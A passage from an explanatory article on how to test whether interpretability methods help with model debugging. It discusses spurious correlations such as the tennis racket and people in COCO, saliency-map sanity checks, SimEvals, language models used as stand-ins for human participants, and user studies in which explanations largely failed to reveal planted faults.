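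Debugging tasks also differ in what the person does about the fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes one set-up in which users look at explanations and suggest improvements to the model. Success is the gain in test performance after debugging. In another, researchers corrupt some training examples, then measure how many of them users find and how much the model improves after relabelling. A method could do well at the second task without helping with the first.

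### The tennis racket

Chen and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with an imaginary team of a data scientist who wants to debug an object detector and a researcher who knows interpretability methods. In talks that the paper calls the "consumer-researcher handshake", the two discuss what data they have, how the detector was built and what expertise they would need to judge the results. Chen and colleagues chose debugging because data scientists usually know both machine learning and their own subject, which makes the talks easier. A doctor or a loan applicant would probably need more help to turn a worry into a question about a model.

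The researcher first asks what kind of bug the data scientist has in mind, such as bad behaviour on unusual inputs or a spurious correlation. The data scientist suspects the detector may report a tennis racket because it has found a person. This narrows "debugging" to "detecting spurious correlations", and then to "detecting reliance on a positively correlated object", meaning one that often appears with the target. The team can now say what a correct answer would be for any model.

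In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) found that an image classifier relied partly on the presence of people to recognise rackets. The classifier was trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. It recognised the racket in 86.6% of racket photographs that included people, but in only 41.2% of those that didn't. When Plumb and colleagues removed the people from photographs that showed both people and a racket, the prediction changed 63% of the time.

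An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal this. About 99% of COCO's racket photographs include a person, so if the test photographs have the same mix, the classifier finds about 86.1% of all rackets. That is only half a percentage point less than it would find if it recognised rackets equally well without people.

Looking for correlations in the training data would not show what the model relies on either. Plumb and colleagues built training sets in which they controlled how often two objects appeared together. For 5 of 13 pairs, the models lost little or no accuracy on balanced data even as the correlation became almost perfect, which suggests that they weren't relying on it. Conversely, the COCO classifier relied on people to recognise toothbrushes, although people are no more common in toothbrush photographs than in the rest of the collection. The team therefore needs to find out how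 the person affects the model's predictions, as well as how often people and rackets appear together.

### Why negative correlation is a different problem

A model can also learn that one object rules out another. The COCO classifier treated a cat as evidence that there was no tie. Chen and colleagues set such cases aside as a separate problem, because it is harder to tell whether one object affects the prediction for another when the two rarely appear together. In COCO, about 3 photographs in 100 show a racket and a person, but only a few in 10,000 show a tie and a cat.

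An explanation also has less to display when a model relies on an object's absence. If a photograph shows a tie and no cat, the cat's absence may help the model find the tie, but a saliency map has no cat to highlight. Plumb and colleagues report that earlier methods for finding spurious objects had found only positive patterns. In their tests, most earlier repair methods were also ineffective against negative patterns. A team with a method for a positive pattern, like the racket's, would have to test it again on a negative one, like the tie's.

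### Trying simpler checks first

The team should show that simpler diagnostics struggle with the task before choosing an interpretability method. Chen and colleagues cite research on joint decisions in which the model's own confidence was a competitive alternative to explanations. Nanda recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a language model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those have failed.

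Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers grade interpretability methods "on a curve" by comparing them only with each other. They want to know how much a method adds to standard techniques such as prompting or further training. This is a slightly different test, because a method could add something useful even where a simpler technique already works fairly well.

By Chen and colleagues' rule, the tennis-racket team may not need an interpretability method. Once it suspects that people are the problem, it can compare the detector's accuracy on racket photographs with and without people. It can also cover the people and count how many predictions change, as Plumb and colleagues did. You could call this second check a form of global feature attribution, but the team gets its answer as a single number and doesn't have to interpret a picture.

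Plumb and colleagues could even search for faults that nobody suspected. They checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. But this search relied on outlines of the objects in each photograph, which many datasets lack, and it would miss anything that nobody had labelled. In another of their experiments, a model that classified skin lesions had learned to rely on brightly coloured stickers, which the dataset didn't label. The case for an explanation is stronger there, because it might draw attention to a feature that nobody has labelled.

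### Two ways to search the taxonomy

If simpler checks fail, the team can start from the technical objectives and choose the one that best fits the target use case. This is always possible, but the choice depends on the researcher's knowledge and intuition, so it is only a hypothesis about what will help. A researcher with a new method does the same after placing the method in a cluster.

The team can also start from the use cases and first try methods that have already worked on the same problem or a similar one. Chen and colleagues give no rule for how similar two problems must be. Being in the same category of bug is not enough. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods could reveal the sky and forest backgrounds but could not conclusively identify mislabelled examples, although both faults come from the training data.

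### Choosing two methods for the racket

Chen and colleagues suppose that nobody has published results on positively correlated objects, so their team starts from the technical objectives. The team considers local explanations because it wants to understand individual photographs.

The team rejects approximation because a simple formula is unlikely to imitate the detector well as pixel values vary, and even a good imitation is unlikely to mean much. Making a few pixels slightly brighter doesn't remove a person from a photograph, so a formula that describes the effect of such changes is little help in working out whether the person matters. This objection is weaker against LIME, which switches off whole patches of the image.

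The team chooses feature attribution because a picture of the most important regions might show that the detector is relying on the person. Chen and colleagues don't discuss sample importance here, although the fault comes from the training photographs. Adebayo and colleagues thought methods that rank training examples might suit some debugging tasks better than attribution.

The shortlist has two methods. Grad-CAM, an existing attribution method, uses a neural network's gradients to produce a saliency map. The team's own new counterfactual method finds the image patches that must change to turn the prediction from "tennis racket" to "no tennis racket", and displays them as if they were a saliency map.

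The second method, a cross-cluster adaptation, assumes that the patches that change most are the most important. That assumption could fail as it did for the loan applicant, whose smallest counterfactual changed only the debt and made savings seem irrelevant. If changing either the racket or the person would reverse the prediction, the smallest change may involve only the racket. The map would then leave the person unmarked, even though the detector relies on both.

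An ordinary saliency map can mislead too. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a photograph containing a person and a racket. The classifier missed the racket once they removed the person, and it still predicted a racket when they removed the racket instead. Yet a viewer might conclude from the saliency map that the person didn't matter. A convincing map is therefore weak evidence that either method works, so the team has to test both on models whose reliance on people it already knows.

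## How can one test whether a method helps with a use case?

The tennis-racket team can test whether each method's explanations are faithful to the detector. It can also test whether they are useful, meaning that data scientists who see them become better at telling which detectors rely on people.

### Why a faithful explanation may not be useful

The refused loan applicant's Shapley value of +3 for debt is faithful because it matches the definition exactly, but it doesn't show that more debt would lower the score.

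Even an explanation that contains the right information can fail if people misread it. Its usefulness depends on what they already know, how the explanation looks and what instructions come with it. Faithfulness tests don't involve readers, so they can't detect these problems.

Researchers also have to choose a faithfulness test that fits the question people will use the explanation to answer. The racket team plans to display a counterfactual as if it were a saliency map, so it should test the result as an attribution. Scores can mislead when researchers compare methods, because a method usually does well on the score it was built to optimise. A complicated imitation of a model will also tend to match the model better than a short formula does, but it will be harder to read.

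Faithfulness tests are still worth running because they are cheap and catch methods that don't work as intended. If researchers can show that a faithfulness score correlates with people's success at a task, they can also use the score to rule out poor methods before paying for a user study.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a test should match the claim it is meant to support. They distinguished three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

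| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for a loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The people the explanations are for | The real task, or part of it | Refused applicants receive explanations, and researchers count how many later qualify. |
| Human-grounded | Often volunteers without special expertise | A simplified task | Volunteers judge whether more debt would raise the score. |
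| Functionally grounded | Nobody | An automatic calculation | A program measures how closely a short formula imitates the model. |

For real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing a method's explanations with ones people write. Their simplified tasks include forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output and work out what would have to change to get a different one. Later researchers often show people an altered input instead and ask them to predict the new output.

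Doshi-Velez and Kim think automatic tests are most appropriate once studies with people have validated the type of explanation. They also accept such tests when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

They left open which automatic scores predict success in which applications. One could find out by filling in a large table, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and each method's performance in the cells. An algorithm could then look for patterns and predict which methods suit a new task, much as an online shop predicts what a customer will like from other people's purchases. But every cell requires an expensive test in a real application. The taxonomy that Chen and colleagues proposed four years later requires much the same evidence.

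### Testing the two racket methods

In Chen and colleagues' example, the team first tests faithfulness by checking each method against its own definition of importance. For the counterfactual method, the team confirms that the patches on the map affect the prediction.

The team then runs a simulation, building some sets of photographs in which two objects usually appear together and others in which they appear independently. It trains models on both kinds of set and uses controlled test photographs to confirm which models rely on the second object. It scores each explanation by how strongly the explanation highlights that object, then calculates how well the scores match the models' known reliance on it. The team needs the models without the fault because a method that highlighted the second object in every photograph would look excellent on the faulty models alone.

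Finally, data scientists look at explanations of several models and say which ones rely on the spurious correlation. The team knows the right answers, so it can compare how accurate the data scientists are with each method. It should also include a group who see only the photographs and predictions, to test whether either method is better than no explanation.

In this hypothetical example, running both tests helps the team find the source of a failure. If the maps do well in the simulation but the data scientists do badly, the maps contain the needed information and the problem is how people read them. If the maps do badly in the simulation, a better display is unlikely to help.

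### Explanations of random networks

An explanation meant to show what a model has learned should change when that learning is erased. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran "sanity checks" of this kind and found that saliency maps could still look plausible after the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. Anyone who finds such a map convincing must be responding to something other than what the network learned, perhaps the outlines of objects in the image.

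*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) lists similar failures for many other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If you test 100 unrelated patterns at the usual 5% threshold, about five will pass by chance.

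Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, a language model, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its internal activations that matched whether each review was positive. Several patterns passed the 5% threshold. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, could also predict the sentiment to some extent, although the network had learned nothing.

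A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes the chance correlations. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than a random network would produce. Even random layers pass on some information about the words in a sentence, so a probe may detect "wonderful" or "dull" when the network has not learned what either word means.

One proposed test is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained network's result stands out. The chance of it beating all of 20 random copies by luck is 1/21, or just under 5%. When Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. Researchers can ask narrower questions by randomising only one block of layers, or by using a copy from partway through training.

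A method can fail this check even if its calculations are correct. A random network is still a function, so its outputs have correct Shapley values. But failure undermines the claim that the explanation reveals something the model learned. Passing also proves little, and Méloux and colleagues themselves call the check a low bar.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues go further and propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest average error:

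L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The straight lines fitted to the loan model had a slope of −2 for debts close to $30,000 and +1 for all debts up to $30,000. On this view, the two slopes estimate different quantities, and the disagreement disappears once the researcher says which questions matter.

Sometimes several explanations fit equally well. For example, a bank might approve anyone who has a guarantor or savings, and an applicant might have both. A researcher who tests only whether a single fact is enough for approval will find that the guarantor is enough, and also that the savings are enough. Repeating the test won't separate these two explanations. The researcher has to remove the facts separately and together to learn that the bank accepts either. Méloux and colleagues argue that most common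 interpretability tasks have this problem. They want researchers to report all the explanations that fit, along with a measure of uncertainty.

They keep studies of what people understand out of this framework, so an explanation could meet all its requirements and still not help a data scientist. But they point out that tests of usefulness can also produce spurious findings if researchers neglect uncertainty or leave out a proper comparison.

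### Screening explanations with an algorithm

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test only a few methods, often the most popular ones. In 2022, Chen and colleagues introduced SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations, to help them choose. The procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers generate many questions. Each contains exactly what a participant would see, such as a person's data and a SHAP score for each feature, and comes with the correct answer.
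2. They train a neural network, called the agent, to predict the answers.
3. They measure the agent's accuracy on new questions. They repeat the process with each type of explanation, and once with no explanation.

If an agent with plenty of training does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably lacks the information needed for the task. Researchers don't need to know in advance how to use the explanation, because the agent learns this from the examples.

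In one task, the agent had to judge whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. Chen and colleagues framed this as judging whether a piece of furniture, given its height, length and price, would cost more if it were longer. They trained 10,000 small pricing models, one for each question, so that the agent couldn't memorise how a single model behaved. In some models, the price rose with length up to a point and then fell, while in the others it fell and then rose. With LIME, the agent reached 93% accuracy after four training examples. With SHAP, it reached 65% after 1,000, compared with 60% when it had no explanation.

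Another task was to detect a bug in a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. The bug came from replacing some high earners' ages with the average age, 38, as if the real ages were missing. A model trained on this data can learn to treat an age of exactly 38 as a sign of a high income. An explanation of a single prediction hardly reveals this. With SHAP, the agent detected the bug 63% of the time from one person's explanation, 84% of the time from ten, and almost always from 100. Chen and colleagues therefore gave human participants charts that combined the explanations for 1,000 people.

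### Which explanations helped people

Chen and colleagues recruited participants for these two tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned 20 people to each condition. Everyone practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. For a third task, predicting the model's output, Chen and colleagues compared their agents with the participants in Hase and Bansal's earlier study, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020).

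The table gives people's average accuracy. The Anchors method finds if-then rules under which the prediction rarely changes. A generalised additive model (GAM) is a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

| Task | LIME | SHAP | GAM | Anchors | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | 81.9% | not tested | not tested | 75.8% | 70.7% |
| Judge the effect of raising a feature | 69.4% | 41.4% | 45.7% | not tested | 48.6% |
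| Spot the missing-value bug | 48.0% | 67.4% | 64.4% | not tested | 40.7% |

The best method depended on the task. LIME did better when people had to judge the effect of a longer table, because they needed a slope and LIME estimates one. SHAP doesn't, and Kumar and colleagues had already given reasons to expect it to fail there. SHAP did better on the missing-value bug. A chart of SHAP scores against age can show a spike at 38, whereas LIME's simple local formulas probably smooth it away.

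These figures are rough because each condition had only 20 people. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's 69.4% in the furniture task runs from 57% to 82%, partly because some participants learned to use the scores well and others never did. LIME's lead over the other conditions was still statistically significant. People given SHAP did worse than people given no explanation, but that difference was not significant, so the study doesn't show that SHAP hurt their performance.

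The evidence from the bug task is weaker. SHAP and GAM each beat LIME, but the differences were only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.041 and 0.036). People who saw only the model's predictions scored 40.7%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so comparing against them overstates how much the explanations helped. SHAP's advantage is about 27 points over this group but about 17 over guessing. GAM's result is also hard to compare with the others, because the GAM was itself the model people were judging, while SHAP and LIME explained a different one.

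The instructions also affected how participants interpreted the scores. In a pilot of the furniture task, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Many took this to mean that increasing the length would increase the price. The researchers shortened the definition for the main study so that people would learn from the feedback instead. Someone using SHAP at work would be more likely to see a definition like the one in the pilot, and would get no feedback.

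The experiments didn't compare explanations with direct checks on either task. Anyone who can run the pricing model can enter a greater length and see what happens to the price. A data scientist who suspects the missing-value bug can count how many high earners are exactly 38. The experiments are good evidence that explanations differ in what they help with, but they don't show that people needed an explanation for either task.

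### How secure is the result for predicting outputs?

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two models, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted incomes, first without explanations and then with them. The model had got half of the forward-simulation inputs wrong, so students who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

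The 81.9% in the table comes from the income data and combines two kinds of test. In the forward tests, students studied examples with explanations, then predicted the outputs for new inputs without explanations. In the counterfactual tests, they saw an explanation of one prediction, then predicted the output for an altered version of the same input.

Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two datasets, with about four tests per combination. LIME improved accuracy by 11 points on the income data, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 20, but by only 1 point on film reviews. The p-value for the income result was 0.014. A strict correction for ten comparisons would require a value below 0.005, so the result is promising but could be due to chance.

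Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. They found no evidence that the students were more accurate with explanations they rated higher. A combination of four methods received some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. Asking people whether they find an explanation helpful is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they can do with it.

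In all three tasks, large differences between the agents matched differences between people. The match is least convincing for predicting outputs, because the agent's task was easier than the students' task in the forward tests. The agent's input included an explanation of the prediction it had to make, and LIME's explanation included an estimate of the answer. When Chen and colleagues kept only the weights from LIME's explanation, the agent's accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94% to 86%, only slightly above the 82% it achieved with no explanation.

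The agents were also far more accurate than people. In the furniture task, the fully trained agent scored 99.7% with LIME, compared with 69.4% for participants. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend SimEvals only for choosing what to test in a human study. They also advise checking faithfulness separately, because an agent can learn to get the right answers from an explanation that would mislead a person.

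### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers now have a language model predict another model's outputs, with and without an explanation. Unlike a SimEvals agent, which starts with no knowledge of the task, a language model has already learned a great deal, so it may be able to answer correctly without using the explanation.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test examples were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. For a classifier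 that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation method described "dentist" with words about dentistry and another with words about professors and scholarship, but both led to the same average score.

One possible fix is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which category each label stands for. Poché and colleagues made up a worthless explanation that did only this, and it outscored every real method. They recommend including a fake explanation like this in such tests, and choosing tasks that the language model can't easily solve by itself. Their predictors were fairly small models that did not reason step by step, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

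A stronger predictor, GPT-5-mini, did gain a lot from some explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave it explanations of how three small language models had answered a question about a passage, then had it predict their answers to another question about the same passage. A model's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points. The sentence with the highest attribution score raised it by 10 to 17 points, and the top-scoring words made almost no difference.

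Much of the benefit from the reasoning had little to do with the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18 points when predicting the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from help with the passage, and the rest from insight into Llama.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic about the explanations that language models give of their own answers. In their tests, these explanations improved other models' predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations from the models that explained themselves best corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

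None of these experiments shows that people would benefit in the same way. The most direct comparison comes from Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), in which 28 people and two language models predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The language models' accuracy rose by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average, but these gains aren't directly comparable with people's because the models were tested on more questions and also on explanations from two other models.

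On the questions that people answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guesses would match half the time. This is one small study of one kind of question, but it gives little reason to use a language model's gains to estimate a person's.

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) argues that researchers who use language models to draw conclusions about people must first show that the models resemble people. It also notes that simulated answers can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. A language model is a suitable test subject if it will be using the explanations itself, for example as an automated auditor. If the user will be a data scientist or a loan applicant, researchers can use language models to narrow down the candidate methods, but they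 still need to test the remaining ones on people.

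## Which methods help people find bugs in a model?

Participants in the SimEvals studies practised on the same fault they had to spot. Data scientists rarely get that practice at work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular tools, the SHAP package and a GAM with a chart of each feature's curve.

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about the problems they often run into, then built those problems into a set of census records and trained models on the records to predict whether people had high incomes. Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model, six with the GAM and five with SHAP.

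| Problem | Form it took in the study | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | A tenth of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average. | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names. | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features recorded the same facts about education. | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Four wide bands replaced the exact number of weekly working hours. | 3 of 11 |
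| Outdated data | The records dated from 1994. | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Participants had to suggest improvements from 20 wrong predictions. | 8 of 11 |

Most participants missed the first four problems, although the researchers asked about the relevant features. When asked about the relationship between age and income, for instance, 7 of the 11 failed to identify the problem behind the spike at 38. More people noticed the outdated data, but a chart isn't needed to doubt a model trained on records from 1994. When Chen and colleagues later tested the missing-value fault, people with SHAP charts did only somewhat better than guessing.

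Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a standard tutorial. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Many leaned towards deploying a model despite noticing something suspicious about it, even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

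None of the 11 worked without a tool, so their results can't show whether either tool helped. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

The SHAP scores themselves were probably not the problem. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes checking tabular data by training a GAM on the same data as the complex model. If the GAM easily matches the complex model's accuracy, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that data. The census data seems to pass, since the GAM was 90.7% accurate and the model that SHAP explained was 90.4% accurate. But people can still misread SHAP scores when the data passes. The loan formula is itself a GAM, and people could mistake its SHAP scores for slopes.

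### Saliency maps and four planted faults

In their 2020 tests, Adebayo and colleagues applied 15 attribution methods to image classifiers they had deliberately damaged. They compared the resulting maps using a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The maps did best on the spurious backgrounds. For a dog in a bamboo forest, they mostly highlighted the forest, and their similarity to a reference map based on the background alone ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. They did badly on wrong labels. When one network had learned the right label for a training image and another had learned the wrong label, the similarity between their maps of that image was 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer would see little difference.

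The methods differed in whether they could detect reset weights. Guided Backprop and several similar methods modify how gradients flow backwards through a network. Their maps hardly changed when the researchers reset the network's upper layers, so they could not reveal that fault.

Judging maps by eye can mislead, because two maps can look alike but rank the pixels' importance differently. To test unfamiliar inputs, researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits and compared its maps with those of a network trained on clothing. With Integrated Gradients, the maps' visual similarity was 0.69, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was about zero.

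Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. Depending on the attribution method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a normal model, 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels.

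The maps had little to do with the low rating for wrong labels. Participants mostly said that they had rejected the model because it named the wrong breeds, and they mostly gave the same reason for reset weights and unfamiliar dogs. The backgrounds were the only case in which most participants cited the maps, which had not highlighted what they expected, and some recommended that model anyway. People may rely on maps more in subjects they know less well than dogs, where they can't tell that a prediction is wrong.

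### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Researchers already knew about the backgrounds in the 2020 tests and the snow that LIME exposed in photographs of wolves. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Unknown faults occur in medicine, and the paper cites a network for detecting hip fractures that had relied on the type of scanner.

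They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital's name tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty, so a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones.

To verify that it had, the researchers took images without the signal that the network had not assigned to the chosen class j. They added the signal and measured how many predictions moved into that class:

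score = P( f(x with the signal) = j ), over images x where f(x) ≠ j

They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

They then compared attribution maps in several ways. The table gives the structural similarity on all three datasets for networks tested with the tag. The first column of scores covers plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

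| Measure | Maps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty network on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal networks on an untagged image | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal networks on a tagged image | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | Normal network on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

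A high score on the known-signal measure means the map points to the tag. The maps scored fairly well for tags but not for blur, where no method scored above 0.35.

The false-alarm scores are more troubling. In the dog photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 against the ideal map when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when the network ignored it. Plain gradients scored slightly higher for the network that ignored the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

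### What the "cause for concern" scores can support

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that attribution doesn't reveal the fault when the signal is unknown and absent from the image. A high score means that the faulty network's maps look like a normal network's. But they describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, and the three gradient methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so on their own scale those maps looked quite different from a normal network's. Only the Guided Backprop result clearly supports their conclusion.

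The low scores don't show that attribution helps people find bugs either, because two normal networks trained from different random starting points might also produce maps with a similarity of 0.35. Adebayo and colleagues don't report that comparison. Practitioners also usually have only one network, so they have no normal map to compare against and can't tell that theirs is odd.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found another reason to distrust the measure. They made ideal heatmaps, which showed exactly what each network relied on, and others from random noise. In a simple test with drawn shapes, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 for cause for concern and the random ones 0.996. Because the measure barely separates perfect explanations from noise, it can't show whether real explanations give a warning.

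### The study with 200 people

The evidence from people is stronger because it measures the decision that matters and includes a group that saw no explanations. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment. They told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the rest.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. The explanations were SmoothGrad, the most influential training images according to influence functions, and TCAV, a concept activation method. To use TCAV, someone collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a simple classifier to recognise the concept in the network's internal activations. TCAV then measures how much the score for a class changes when the activations move towards that concept.

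The table gives the median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led participants to reject the faulty model unless they had been told about the signals. Even then, only the TCAV group rejected it.

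Explanations did have some effect on the uninformed participants. Their median rating for the faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanation methods, a difference that Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. The median rating for the normal model stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, so these explanations seem to have raised some justified doubt about the faulty model. Influence functions lowered the rating for the normal model too, which suggests that they made participants more cautious in general.

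The medians are also noisy. Informed participants without an explanation rated the faulty model above the normal one, which makes little sense. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, so specialists might have done better.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell apart. They also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Influence functions were limited in the same way as TCAV. The most influential training images included many with tags, but only if the user started from a tagged test image.

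The researchers' verification test is a strong alternative to all of these methods for anyone who already suspects a signal. It involves pasting the tag on 100 X-rays and counting how many predictions change. The test takes little expertise, produces one number and also works for blur.

### Warnings that people can't see

Cardozo and colleagues replied that the explanations may contain the warning even if people miss it. Using computer-drawn shapes, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks for each of three signals. They then trained a classifier to tell which explanations came from faulty networks, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each kind. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance.

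Accuracy was above 50% with every type of explanation. On a dataset of flat shapes, it was 72–83% with Integrated Gradients, 80–89% with influential training examples and 71–74% with a method that extracts concepts. On a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, it was 99–100% with Integrated Gradients and 57–87% with the other two types. Accuracy with Integrated Gradients hardly changed for images that contained no signal and belonged to an unaffected class, where people would see nothing suspicious in the heatmaps.

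The classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the fault it had to detect, although the paper's title calls the correlations "unknown". A hospital with one network and no idea what is wrong with it could not train such a classifier. It would have to plant many possible faults in networks of its own and hope that one resembled the real fault. The result still rules out one possible cause of the failures in the 200-person study, namely that a fault leaves no trace in explanations of ordinary images. As with a SimEvals agent, the classifier's success shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people can use it.

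### When a model relies on several objects

A hospital tag is a small feature in one place, but real models may combine several parts of an image. Three of the five people who proposed the taxonomy tested this case in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021). They drew small images with up to three white objects (a letter, a large box and a small box) on a black background. They trained networks to follow seven different rules, then confirmed with new images that each network obeyed its rule.

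Under the two simple rules, only one object mattered. On average, most of the saliency methods placed over half of their highlighting on that object, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and two other methods did not. Even the successful methods shifted some highlighting to irrelevant objects when these appeared in the image.

The methods did much worse on the other five rules, where the answer depended on combinations of objects. Under one rule, for example, the answer depended on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter if the small box was absent. Except for one method on one rule, no method placed most of its highlighting on the right objects in every combination tested. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule, so a viewer could not have worked out which rule the network followed.

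When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far short of the halfway mark in its worst cases, even under the simple rules. They suggest treating results on the simple drawings as a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in practice.

These findings are bad for the tennis-racket team, whose detector may rely on the person in some scenes and the racket in others. A developer can't know beforehand whether a model's rule is simple, and would probably use the map to find out.

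### Finding and repairing spurious patterns by editing images

Plumb and colleagues' system, SPIRE, finds patterns without maps, by removing objects and counting changed predictions, as in the COCO search. A person then decides which patterns are spurious. SPIRE also repairs the model by editing its training data. Suppose a balanced set of 200 photographs has 90 with both a racket and people, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only people and 90 with neither. SPIRE adds edited copies until there are 90 of each kind, so that people no longer help to predict rackets. If the only edits covered people with grey boxes in photographs of rackets, every grey box would appear beside a racket, and the model could learn to rely on the boxes. To avoid this, SPIRE creates equal numbers of edited photographs with and without rackets where possible.

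The researchers tested the repair on a balanced mix of photographs, where the spurious object did not help the model. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

| Task | Balanced photographs, before and after | Original photographs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The patterns found in COCO | 46.2 → 47.3 | 64.1 → 63.7 |
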